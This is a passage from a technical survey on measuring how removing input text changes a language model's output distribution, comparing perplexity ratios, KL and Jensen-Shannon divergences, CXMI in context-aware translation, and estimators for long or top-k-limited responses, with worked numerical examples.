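| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 21.5% |

The second column is less impressive than it looks, because the constant perplexity of 5.70 presumably comes from probabilities that weren't rescaled after noise was added to their logarithms. The noise means the probabilities no longer add up to one. Rescaling them lowers every log-probability by the same amount, which on average equals the KL divergence. With rescaling, the perplexity should rise to about 7.0 at the lowest noise level and about 37 at the next. Dutta and colleagues also say it isn't clear that such noise accurately represents compression.

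In a long text that follows the model's own distribution p, the changes in token log-probabilities can't cancel completely, because the average log ratio is forward KL, which is zero only when nothing has changed. But forward KL can be much smaller than the changes in individual tokens, because for small changes it is about half the variance of the log ratio. If a removal typically moves a token's log-probability up or down by 0.10, KL is about 0.005 nats and perplexity rises by about 0.5%. Exact cancellation, as in the two-token example, can happen only in a short text or one that doesn't follow p.

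This arithmetic is the same whether the model or the input changes, but how often it matters in practice may well differ. There is no particular reason to expect compressing a model to make the actual next token more likely, whereas relevant context usually does. Machine translation is the best place to look for evidence about removed input.

### Conditional cross-mutual information

A document-level translation system receives the sentence to translate together with some of the sentences before it. Having access to those sentences doesn't mean that the system uses them. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, proposed to measure the use of context by the cross-entropy it saves, and called the result conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI:

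CXMI = H(Y given X) − H(Y given X and C)

Here H is the model's cross-entropy, Y is the human translation, X is the sentence to translate, and C is the context. X stays in the input in both runs. In practice the score is an average over a test set:

CXMI ≈ average of ln[probability of Y with the context / probability of Y without it]

CXMI is the average log perplexity ratio, with the human translation as the target and the neighbouring sentences as the removed text. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, CXMI would equal the mutual information between the context and the translation, so it couldn't be negative. With a real model, CXMI can be negative if the context makes the human translations less likely.

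Fernandes and colleagues used one model for both terms, since a difference in cross-entropy between two models might come from their architecture, training or random initialization. They trained the model with varying amounts of context so that it could translate with or without it. This also removes much of the concern, common to most removal experiments, about unusual inputs, because the model has already seen inputs without context during training.

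They trained small English–German and English–French models on about 200,000 sentence pairs, and larger ones that had been pretrained on 82 million and 104 million pairs. The context was up to four previous sentences, either in English (the source side) or in the translation (the target side).

For the small models, the first sentence of context brought the largest gain in CXMI. Further sentences added less and less, and on the source side longer contexts reduced CXMI. The larger English–German model made better use of previous translated sentences than the small one but hardly any use of previous English ones. This result would be hard to get from translation quality alone, which can improve for reasons unrelated to the content of the context. The paper cites earlier work in which context helped mostly by acting as noise during training.

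Fernandes and colleagues then checked whether CXMI is high where context is clearly needed. In the ContraPro test set, the English "it" could become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of a noun that is often in an earlier sentence. For each example, they recorded whether the model preferred the right translation with the context but a wrong one without it. The correlation between this outcome and the example's CXMI was 0.365. On two French test sets, it was 0.315 for pronouns and 0.206 for lexical cohesion (translating a repeated word the same way each time).

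The correlations are modest, and they aren't fully independent evidence, because both quantities depend on the probability of the correct translation with and without context. A perfect correlation was unlikely because CXMI covers every word of the sentence, while the test depends on one word and on whether a wrong alternative is scored higher.

Fernandes and colleagues also raised CXMI by replacing random words in the current source sentence with a placeholder during training, to make the model rely more on the context. CXMI rose at every context size. For a small English–German model that received one previous sentence on each side, accuracy on the pronoun test rose from 61.06 to 66.00 per cent. For the larger model, it rose only from 80.33 to 80.35 per cent. In one example, the German translation of "It makes life hard for us" begins with "Sie" because "it" refers to a lie, and the German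 word for "lie" is feminine. The training change raised that sentence's CXMI by 0.25.

### Scores for single words

An average over a corpus can't show which words depend on the context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) therefore introduced a pointwise version, P-CXMI. For word i of a translation,

P-CXMI = ln[probability of word i with the context / probability of word i without it]

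Both probabilities are also conditioned on the source sentence and the translated words before word i. A positive score means the context made the word more likely. P-CXMI is the log of the perplexity ratio for one token, so a score of 0.693 (with natural logarithms) means that removing the context halves the word's probability.

The study computed P-CXMI for TED talks translated from English into 14 languages, with up to three previous translated sentences as context. The test set had 3,385 sentences in each language. These are some of the averages:

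| | German | Spanish | French | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus (CXMI) | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Second-person singular pronouns | 0.226 | −0.021 | 0.357 | 0.412 | – | – |
| Nouns | −0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Punctuation | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.353 | 0.106 |

The German corpus average of 0.008 is so low that context seems almost useless. With natural logarithms, it corresponds to a perplexity ratio of 1.008. The ratio for second-person singular pronouns is 1.25 in German and 1.51 in Russian. English has only "you", while these languages have a familiar and a formal word, and earlier sentences often show which one the speaker uses. Such pronouns are a small part of any text, so they barely affect the average. Context also made German nouns slightly less likely, which offsets some of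 the gain. Dutta and colleagues described the same cancellation, but here it occurs between words, in an experiment that does change the input.

A large reduction in cross-entropy doesn't have to come from the meaning of the context, so the high averages for Japanese and Chinese need careful interpretation. In Japanese, punctuation scores 0.353, more than five times the corpus average. This may be because translators punctuated their talks in different styles and the previous sentences show which style a translator used, but that is a guess.

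The study mainly used P-CXMI to find words for people to examine. The researchers looked through the highest scores and identified five situations in which translators need context: formality, pronoun choice, verb forms, lexical cohesion and ellipsis (words that English leaves out but the translation needs). They then wrote rules to tag such words automatically. They report that tagged words generally had higher scores than untagged ones. In Russian, for example, tagged words averaged 0.056 and untagged words 0.009. In Chinese, however, tagged words averaged less than untagged ones, at 0.009 compared with 0.017. Spanish words tagged for ellipsis averaged −0.111, so context made them less likely, but a native speaker found that only about half of the Spanish ellipsis tags were correct.

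### Perplexity in recent studies of context

The log perplexity ratio has since moved from translation to the checking of answers that a model bases on documents. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores a fixed answer with the full context, with no context, and with each chunk of the context removed in turn. Two of its scores are

gap = mean over the answer's tokens of [ln p(token, full context) − ln p(token, no context)]

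drop = the largest value, over all chunks, of the mean of [ln p(token, full context) − ln p(token, context without that chunk)]

The gap is the log perplexity ratio when every chunk is removed, and the drop is the same ratio when only the most influential chunk is removed. An answer that the documents don't support should score low on both.

It makes sense to use both the gap and the drop because they fail in different cases. Suppose two chunks each state the answer. Each answer token has a probability of 0.50 with the full context, 0.45 without either one of the chunks, and 0.05 with no context. The gap is 2.30 nats, but the drop is only 0.11 because the remaining chunk still states the answer. The study also takes the mean of the drops and the average of the two largest, because a claim may rest on several passages. Neither helps in this example because every drop is small. Two further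 scores replace the log ratio at each token with JSD, which includes the words that the answer didn't use but doesn't show whether the answer's token became more or less likely.

In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) used perplexity to measure how the influence of earlier text falls with distance. He kept a short target passage fixed, gave the model more and more of the text before it, up to about 1,000 tokens, and recorded how much the perplexity of the target fell. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the ten corpora came from six language families.

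As a control, Barenholtz gave the models sequences of random tokens, in which the order carries no information. Perplexity still fell as the context grew, much as it did for real text. A longer context lowers perplexity partly because it indicates which kinds of tokens are likely. He therefore subtracted the fall that the same words produced in scrambled order. The remainder was close to zero for random sequences and positive at every distance for real text. By the same logic, a rise in perplexity after a removal doesn't show that the model had used the meaning of the removed sentences, since it may have used only their vocabulary. Putting the sentences back with their words scrambled would help to separate the two, although scrambled text is an unusual input.

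Barenholtz measured the difference between perplexities and found that the influence of a token d places back is roughly proportional to 1/d, with an average exponent of 1.04. When he repeated the analysis in nats, the exponent was 1.18. He regards both as close to 1, the value at which every tenfold stretch of distance contributes the same total influence. But the tokens 100 to 1,000 places back contribute 9 per cent less in total than those 10 to 100 places back if the exponent is 1.04, and 34 per cent less if it is 1.18. How evenly influence spreads over distance therefore depends partly on whether one subtracts perplexities or their logarithms.

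All of these scores depend on the probability of one fixed text, and a removal can change the rest of the model's output a lot without changing that probability. *SELD* (2026) addresses the case where shortening a document removes the supporting evidence but the model still gives the same answer. It takes the model's raw scores for every possible next word on the original and shortened inputs, and centres each set so that adding a constant to all the scores makes no difference. It then measures the angle between the two sets, which a uniform change in confidence doesn't affect. For the four answers in the Paris example, the angle is 86 degrees for removal B, whose perplexity ratio for Paris is exactly 1. The angle is only 6 degrees for removal A, which has the highest ratio of the three, because A mostly made the model less confident and left the pattern of its scores almost unchanged.

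## When do the measures rank the same removals differently?

The measures put the three removals from the Paris passage in three different orders.

| Measure | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δp | 0.20 | 0 | −0.09 | A, B, C |
| Perplexity ratio for Paris | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.89 | A, B, C |
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.09 | A, B, C |
| Forward KL, nats | 0.092 | 0.569 | 0.528 | B, C, A |
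| JSD, nats | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.032 | B, C, A |
| Reverse KL, nats | 0.110 | 0.569 | 0.095 | B, A, C |

Δp and the perplexity ratio always give the same order for a single input. They put A ahead of B because they leave out Lyon and Rome. Total variation distance, the total amount of probability that moved, includes every answer but still puts A slightly ahead. KL and JSD put B first because they also depend on the proportion by which each probability changed. A multiplied Lyon's probability by 1.5, while B divided it by 20.

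C comes last under Δp because Paris gained probability, so its score is negative. Ranking by the absolute value of Δp would give the order A, C, B. KL and JSD are never negative. Forward KL ranks C well above A because it gives the sharp drop in Nice's probability a weight of 0.09. Reverse KL gives that drop a weight of 0.0001, so it ranks C below A.

The missing sign can matter a lot in practice. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model with the original, and separated the answers that compression corrected from those it spoiled. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers but 0.00 with the benchmark score. For 16 versions of a second model, the correlations were 0.55 and −0.24. The log of the perplexity ratio has a sign but predicted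 the scores no better, with correlations of 0.09 for the first model and −0.25 for the second. These measurements used Wikipedia text, but KL measured on responses closer to the benchmark tasks did no better.

### Total variation and Pinsker's inequality

There are limits to how far the measures can disagree. For any p and q, with KL in nats,

|Δp| ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2)

The left-hand inequality holds because p and q each sum to one. The total probability lost by some answers therefore equals the total gained by others, and total variation distance is that total. The change in the predicted class's probability is one of those losses or gains, so it can't exceed the total. In removal A, Paris was the only answer to lose probability, so the change and the distance are both 0.20. In removal B, the change is 0 and the distance is 0.19.

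The right-hand inequality is Pinsker's inequality. The name is a bit of a misattribution according to Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls*, since Csiszár and Kullback obtained this explicit form in 1967. (Their paper defines total variation without the half, so the formula looks different there.)

The proof starts by merging answers into groups. Suppose a group of answers has a total probability of P on the full input and Q on the reduced input. Each answer's probability is the group's total times the answer's share of it, so its log ratio is ln(P/Q) plus the log ratio of the two shares. Averaging over the group gives

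group's part of forward KL = P × ln(P/Q) + P × KL(shares under p ‖ shares under q)

Treating the group as a single answer leaves only the first term. The second term is a KL divergence times a probability, so it can't be negative. Merging answers therefore lowers KL, or leaves it unchanged if the shares are the same under p and q.

Now put all the answers that lost probability into one group and the rest into another. Let a be the first group's total under p and b its total under q, so that the total variation distance is a − b. The KL between the two merged distributions is

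a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The merged KL is zero when b equals a. Its slope with respect to b is (b − a)/[b(1 − b)], and b(1 − b) is never more than ¼. So as b falls below a, the merged KL rises at a rate of at least 4(a − b), which is the rate at which 2(a − b)² rises. The merged KL is therefore at least 2(a − b)², and the full KL is at least as large as the merged one. Dividing by two and taking the square root gives Pinsker's inequality.

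For removal A, the limit √(0.092/2) is 0.215, just above the total variation distance of 0.20. The limit is much looser for B (0.53 against a distance of 0.19) and C (0.51 against 0.09). Since total variation is the same in both directions, the inequality also holds for reverse KL, which gives a tighter limit of 0.22 for C.

A small KL therefore guarantees a small Δp. If forward KL is 0.005 nats, the predicted class's probability can't have changed by more than 0.05. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) derives a related guarantee for models that attend to only some of the earlier tokens. If the top token's probability exceeds the runner-up's by m, and forward KL is below m²/2, the top token can't change. Paris leads Lyon by 0.50, so the threshold is 0.125. Removal A's KL is 0.092, so Paris must have stayed first. Paris also stayed first after removals B and C, whose KLs are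 above the threshold, so a high KL doesn't show that the answer changed.

A changed answer can also give a lower bound on KL. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measured the influence of retrieved documents by removing one at a time and generating a new answer. Their software didn't provide token probabilities, so they couldn't compute KL. They proved that if the model gave its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the removal changed which token was most likely, forward KL at that position was at least 2(½ − ε)². For a top token with a probability of 0.90, the bound is 0.32 nats.

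An unchanged token proves much less. In their example, a removal lowers the top token from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises its only rival from 0.10 to 0.40. The answer stays the same, but KL is well above zero. (The paper gives it as 0.092 nats, but the formula gives 0.226.)

### The minimum KL for a given Δp

Merging every answer except the predicted class shows how much of the KL has to do with that class. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, used this split to study how a small image classifier learns to imitate a larger one:

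forward KL = KL(predicted class against the rest) + (1 − p(c)) × KL(shares among the other answers)

| Part of forward KL, nats | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris against the rest | 0.082 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Among the other answers | 0.010 | 0.569 | 0.505 |
| Total | 0.092 | 0.569 | 0.528 |

(The column for C is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

For removal A, the first part is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.50), or 0.082. It depends only on the probability of Paris before and after, so any removal that takes Paris from 0.70 to 0.50 has a KL of at least 0.082. The actual KL is slightly higher because Rome's share of the remaining probability rose from 3 to 10 per cent. The first row and the absolute value of Δp both rank the removals A, C, B. The order under forward KL comes almost entirely from the second row.

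The minimum KL also depends on the starting probability. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 requires a KL of at least 0.020 nats, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 requires at least 0.081, although Δp is 0.10 in both cases. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of 0.020 for both. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a bound based on the exact two-outcome KL is never looser than Pinsker's.

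Forward KL has no corresponding maximum. If removal B had cut Lyon to 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with Rome gaining the difference, forward KL would be 1.49 nats. With Lyon at 0.000001 it would be 2.41 nats, and it keeps growing as Lyon approaches zero, while Δp stays at zero. Knowing the total variation distance doesn't set a maximum either, since Berend and colleagues note that KL can be infinite at any nonzero distance.

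JSD does have a maximum. If Paris stays at 0.70, only the other 0.30 of the probability can move between answers, so JSD can't exceed 0.30 × 0.693, or 0.208 nats.

The factor 1 − p(c) reduces the weight of the other answers when the model is confident. Zhao and colleagues consider this a flaw for training, because confident predictions contain useful information about the other classes. It seems more reasonable for a removal study, since a change among answers with a combined probability of 0.01 would rarely affect what the model says. Such a change can still add noticeably to the total, because the factor multiplies a KL divergence that has no upper limit.

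### Two classes

With two classes, there is only one other answer, and it always has all of the remaining probability. The second part of the split is therefore zero, and q depends only on the probability of the predicted class. In the next table, the predicted class has a probability of 0.70 before each removal.

| Predicted class after removal | Δp | Perplexity ratio | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
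|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.021 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.583 | 0.534 | 0.133 |
| 0.88 | −0.18 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.025 |

Every measure ranks the first three rows in the same order, and the same is true of any removals that only lower the predicted class's probability. Both KL divergences and JSD are convex functions of q (their curves bend upwards) with a minimum of zero where q equals p, so they rise as that probability falls further below its starting value. Δp and the perplexity ratio also rise.

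The measures agree on the ranking except for the last row, where the probability rises to 0.88. Δp and the perplexity ratio rank this rise below every fall, but KL and JSD rank it above the fall to 0.50. Taking the absolute value of Δp doesn't remove the disagreement, because the rise is 0.18 and the fall is 0.20. KL and JSD score the rise higher because it cuts the other class from 0.30 to 0.12, a larger proportional change than the fall from 0.70 to 0.50.

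The agreement also depends on p being fixed. When p differs between inputs, a fall from 0.55 to 0.43 has a larger Δp than a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 (0.12 compared with 0.10), but a smaller forward KL (0.029 nats compared with 0.081).

The choice of measure may therefore seem to hardly matter in a test on a two-class sentiment model, even though it could matter a great deal for next-token prediction. Similarly, *Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) showed that one property is unique to KL within a broad family of divergences only when there are at least three outcomes.

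### Large vocabularies

If a language model's top token has a probability of 0.20, the remaining 0.80 can move among tens of thousands of other tokens without changing Δp. This creates far more ways for KL and JSD to rank removals differently from Δp, especially at positions where many continuations are plausible.

KL over a whole vocabulary also takes a lot of memory, so some researchers use only the most likely tokens. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, merge all the remaining tokens into one "tail token" instead of dropping them. The difference can change the order of the Paris removals:

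| Forward KL, nats | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four answers | 0.092 | 0.569 | 0.528 | B, C, A |
| Top two, with the rest merged | 0.085 | 0.493 | 0.145 | B, C, A |
| Top two only, rescaled to add up to one | 0.054 | 0.429 | 0.001 | B, A, C |

Merging retains the fall in the combined probability of Nice and Rome, from 0.10 to about 0.01, which rescaling hides. The merged value is never above the full KL, so a large merged value is reliable evidence of a large change, but a small one doesn't reliably show that the change was small. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) warns that even a tail with very little probability can hide a large divergence if the shares inside it have changed enough. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) merges the tail in the same way for JSD, where the error also depends on the tail's size and the changes within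 it.

The rankings often differ less in real experiments than in these examples. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of four models in four ways, such as keeping only the first third or replacing every character with a dot. They compared Δp with the log-probability drop (the log of the perplexity ratio) on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The two measures could have produced different rankings because starting probabilities varied, but their rank correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for every type of change.

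The averages were less consistent. Models tended to rely more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. This trend was significantly stronger for knowledge questions than for mathematics and logic under three of the four changes when measured by log-probability drops, but under only two when measured by Δp.

In a different setting, Pimentel and colleagues found that forward KL, reverse KL and JSD all ranked a set of text alterations in exactly the same order. They altered human-written articles in ways such as cutting them short, deleting "a", "an" and "the", or shuffling the words. They then sorted the texts into clusters and compared the distribution over clusters with that of unaltered articles. They added one to the count in every cluster to avoid infinite values, which also rules out the near-zero probabilities where the three measures differ most.

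## How are the measures computed over generated text?

A language model usually answers with many tokens, and the probability of each one depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a passage describes a shop's opening hours, and the model answers a question about them in two words. A researcher removes one sentence from the passage and gets these probabilities:

| | Full input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|
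| First word: "Open" / "Closed" | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Second word after "Open": "today" / "tomorrow" | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 |
| Second word after "Closed": "today" / "tomorrow" | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 |

If the model writes a new answer for each input, it might produce "Open today" on the full input and "Closed tomorrow" on the reduced one. The forward KL between the two distributions for the second word is then 1.03 nats, but the removed sentence is no longer the only difference between the runs, because the first words also differ. When both distributions follow "Open", the KL for the second word is zero. In longer texts, the same problem affects every position after the first differing word. If the model samples its words at random, even two answers to the same input soon diverge.

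Researchers therefore usually score a forced response, a fixed text whose tokens are the same under both inputs. This takes little computing, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token without generating the text again. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) uses this method to compare two versions of a model. It samples completions of up to 512 tokens from one version, then passes the prompt and completion through the other. In a removal experiment, the same model scores the completion twice, once after the full input and once after the input with tokens removed.

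A forced response can also hide some of the influence of the removed text. If the response names Paris twice, the model can predict the second mention from the first, even when the passage no longer names Paris. The second mention then gets a low score, even though the model might not have written either mention without the passage.

### Sums and means over tokens

Summing the drops in log-probability over all response tokens gives the drop in log-probability of the whole response. Their mean is the log of the ratio of perplexity after removal to perplexity before it. The sum and the mean rank removals identically when all are scored on the same forced response, because the number of tokens is fixed, but the rankings can differ when responses vary in length.

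Suppose a removal lowers one token's probability from 0.70 to 0.50 and doesn't affect the others. The summed drop in log-probability is 0.336 nats whatever the length of the response, while the mean drop is 0.034 for ten tokens and 0.0017 for 200. The mean therefore makes a decisive word look unimportant if the response contains a lot of routine text. With the sum, small changes across many tokens can outweigh the effect of a decisive word. If an oddly shortened input lowers every token's log-probability by 0.005, the sum for a 200-token response is 1.0, about three times the decisive word's effect. The individual token scores are worth keeping because they distinguish these cases.

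### The chain rule for KL

For KL, the sum over tokens also has an exact meaning. Write P and Q for the distributions over whole responses on the full and reduced inputs. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum:

ln[P(response)/Q(response)] = Σ ln[p(token, given earlier tokens)/q(token, given earlier tokens)]

Now average both sides over responses drawn from P. The left-hand side becomes KL(P‖Q). On the right-hand side, take one position and hold the earlier tokens fixed. Averaging over the next token, with the probabilities in p as weights, gives the next-token KL at that position. The earlier tokens also vary, so the last step is to average over them, and they too come from P. This gives the chain rule:

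KL(P‖Q) = Σ over positions of the average next-token KL, with earlier tokens drawn from P

In the shop example, the first word has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats. The second has a KL divergence of zero after "Open" and 1.758 nats after "Closed". Given the full input, the model writes "Closed" 20 per cent of the time, so the total is 0.193 + 0.20 × 1.758 = 0.544 nats. A direct calculation over the four possible answers gives the same result.

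If the earlier tokens came from the reduced-input model instead, "Closed" would come up half the time and the total would be 1.07 nats, which is neither the forward nor the reverse KL. To get the reverse KL, we sample responses from the reduced-input model and sum the reverse KL at each position, which gives 1.10 nats. Doing the same sum along full-input responses gives only 0.57 nats.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, describe the same constraint in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A divergence between whole responses determines which model must write them, but next-token distributions can be compared on text from either model. They treat the direction of KL and the source of the text as separate choices to study the effect of each. A removal study that reports token-level KL should likewise state its direction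 and the source of the text.

### What one forced response estimates

Nobody can sum over every possible long response, so researchers estimate the KL from samples. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compare several estimators. The simplest draws a response from P and takes its log ratio. They propose computing the exact next-token KL at each position of the sampled response and adding these up. They call this the Rao-Blackwellised estimate, after a general technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the sample.

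| Answer | Probability, full input | Probability, reduced input | Log ratio | Sum of next-token KLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open today | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| Open tomorrow | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| Closed today | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.281 | 1.951 |
| Closed tomorrow | 0.02 | 0.45 | −3.114 | 1.951 |
| Average over full-input answers | | | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Both estimates are right on average, but no single answer in the table gives the true value. The log ratio can also be negative, while the sum of next-token KLs can't, because KL divergence is never negative.

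Amini and colleagues tested the estimates by comparing two models instead of two inputs. One was a GPT-2 model of film reviews, and the other was a version trained further to write positive ones. They used 512 prompts and sampled 4,000 responses for each prompt. The KL between the models was 6.76. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the log ratio and 0.11 for the sum of next-token KLs. With ten responses per prompt, it was 0.05 and 0.03. These estimates combine all the prompts, so an estimate for a single prompt presumably varies much more.

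The paper also gives a proof that the sum of next-token KLs never has higher variance than the log ratio. The shop example contradicts this, since the standard deviation is 0.70 for the sum and 0.61 for the log ratio. An answer that starts with "Closed" has a negative log ratio for its first word and, on average, a large positive one for its second, so the two partly cancel. Averaging each position separately loses this cancellation. The proof seems to miss this because it replaces the single response with an independent copy for each position. The method still reduced the variance in the experiment and may well do so in most practical cases, but this isn't guaranteed.

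A third estimate, which many reinforcement-learning libraries use, adds Q/P − 1 to the log ratio of each response. The extra term averages zero and keeps the estimate from going negative. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The table shows how this can happen. "Closed tomorrow" is 22.5 times as likely on the reduced input, so its estimate is 18.4, while the estimate for every other answer is at most 0.56. An answer that comes up 2 per cent of the time accounts for two-thirds of the average, and a small sample will probably miss it.

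The first two estimates are right on average only if the response is drawn at random from the model's unaltered distribution. Greedy decoding doesn't do this, because it always picks the most likely token. In the shop example it writes "Open today" every time, with a log ratio of 0.470 and a next-token KL sum of 0.193. More runs don't help, because they never produce "Closed", and the removed sentence makes the most difference to what follows that word. In other cases greedy decoding can overestimate the KL. Top-k and nucleus sampling also bias the result by excluding unlikely tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of tokens is less harmful, since the estimate is still right on average for that part of the response, and by the chain rule the KL of that part can't exceed the KL of the full response.

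A greedy response is still a reasonable target for explaining one answer a user received. Its log ratio is the exact change in that answer's log-probability, not an estimate of the KL divergence over all answers.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports that, in its 2026 training experiments, the Rao-Blackwellised approach gave no measurable gain over a simpler method of calculating the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. This result has little bearing on removal experiments, which need the value of the KL divergence rather than its gradient.

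### Why summed JSD can exceed one bit

JSD has no chain rule of this simple form. In the shop example, the JSD between the distributions over whole answers is 0.158 nats. The sum of the JSDs at each word averages 0.124 nats over full-input answers and 0.235 nats over reduced-input answers.

The difference comes from the average distribution, m. The sum over tokens weights p and q equally at every position, so m gives "today" a probability of 0.50 after "Closed". In an equal mixture of whole answers, five-sevenths of the answers that start with "Closed" come from the reduced input, because "Closed" is more likely on that input. The probability of "today" after "Closed" in this mixture is therefore 0.33.

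In the coin-toss game, the whole response gives information about a single toss, so its JSD can't exceed one bit. Adding the JSD at each token uses a new toss for every token, so the sum's upper limit is one bit per token. If each token had the same JSD as removal A, 0.0353 bits, the sum would pass one bit at the 29th token. ARC-JSD, a method for tracing answers to their source passages, uses a sum of this kind. Such a sum can still rank removals. The mean over tokens stays below one bit, but neither the sum nor the mean is the JSD of whole responses.

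### When only the most likely tokens are available

Computing the exact next-token KL requires the full distribution at every position. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a response of 500 tokens, that is about 76 million probabilities for each input. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares options for training that use fewer probabilities. One draws a few extra tokens from the model at each position and stores only their log-probabilities, which is enough for an unbiased estimate of the KL at that position. Another stores the top k tokens and their probabilities. A third uses only one probability per position, that of the token in the response.

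Commercial systems often return only the top k log-probabilities, so the researcher may have to compute the measures from those alone. They can either rescale the visible probabilities, which cut removal C's forward KL from 0.528 to 0.001, or merge the hidden tokens into one. They must also choose which distribution selects the tokens, as Zucchet and Linderman point out. For removal B, the rescaled KL is 0.429 over the top two answers under p but 0.195 over the top two under q, because q's list contains Rome instead of Lyon.

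Nikolić and colleagues sum over the tokens on the reference model's list and rescale each model's list separately. They regard the rest of the vocabulary as irrelevant because the model would never sample from it. If a token is missing from the other list, they give it a fixed, very low log-probability to keep the KL finite. As with any probability floor, the score depends on the value chosen. With two-token lists, removal B would score 1.89 nats if the missing Lyon had a log-probability of −10 and 4.11 if it had −20, compared with 0.569 for the full KL.

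Some conclusions don't require such a choice. If the returned log-probabilities come from the full softmax, the total probability of the hidden tokens is one minus the sum of the visible probabilities. In removal B, q's top two tokens are Paris at 0.70 and Rome at 0.20, so Lyon has at most the remaining 0.10. Its probability must therefore have fallen by at least 0.10, and the actual fall was 0.19. Merging every token that isn't on both lists into one category gives a lower bound on KL. The bound is sometimes useless, as in removal B, where only Paris is on both lists and the bound is zero.

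Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured the hidden probability for a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics. Over 3,200 prompts, the tokens outside the top 20 had an average combined probability of 0.176. Two distributions could agree on all 20 visible tokens and still have a total variation distance of that size. If a system returns raw scores without the constant needed to turn them into probabilities, even the hidden total is unknown, and the average possible distance rises to 0.908.

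Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this difficulty. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers to differently worded questions with a version of JSD that uses only the log-probabilities of the option letters. For human participants, who give no probabilities, they assigned 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. The JSD between two such answers is zero if they match and one bit if they differ.

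### When only generated text is available

If a system returns no probabilities, a researcher can sample many answers to each input and count them. This works reasonably well for one-word answers, except rare ones. In 100 samples, Nice would appear about nine times on the full input and almost certainly never after removal C, so a forward KL computed from the counts would be infinite. Counting fails for long answers because almost every sample is unique. The samples from the two inputs have no answer in common, so their JSD is one bit even if the researcher removed nothing.

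Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meanings of the answers instead. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, so two wordings of the same medical advice should have similar embeddings. Rauba and colleagues calculate the similarity between every two answers to the original input, and between each of those answers and each answer to the changed input. Their score is the JSD between these two sets of similarities. This is a different quantity from the JSD between p and q, so the two can't be compared on the same scale.

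The score is above zero even without a real effect, because random samples differ. To allow for this, the method pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and calculates the score for each split. If 19 of 999 random splits score at least as high as the original grouping, the p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999) = 0.02. The splits reuse the same answers, so they need no further calls to the language model. A high p-value means the test found no change in meaning, but it may have missed one because the sample was small or the embeddings didn't capture the difference.

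In December 2025, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, applied the idea to individual tokens under the name distribution-based sensitivity analysis. They replace each token with several close neighbours in meaning instead of removing it, but the comparison of answers works for any change to the input. It uses the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within each set

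If answers from different inputs are 0.20 apart on average, and answers within each set are 0.10 and 0.12 apart, the result is 2 × 0.20 − (0.10 + 0.12) = 0.18. The paper writes the formula with similarities instead of distances, which would reverse the sign. If the distance is one minus cosine similarity, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two sets' average embeddings, after scaling each embedding to length one. It would therefore not detect a removal that made the answers more varied but left their average embedding unchanged.

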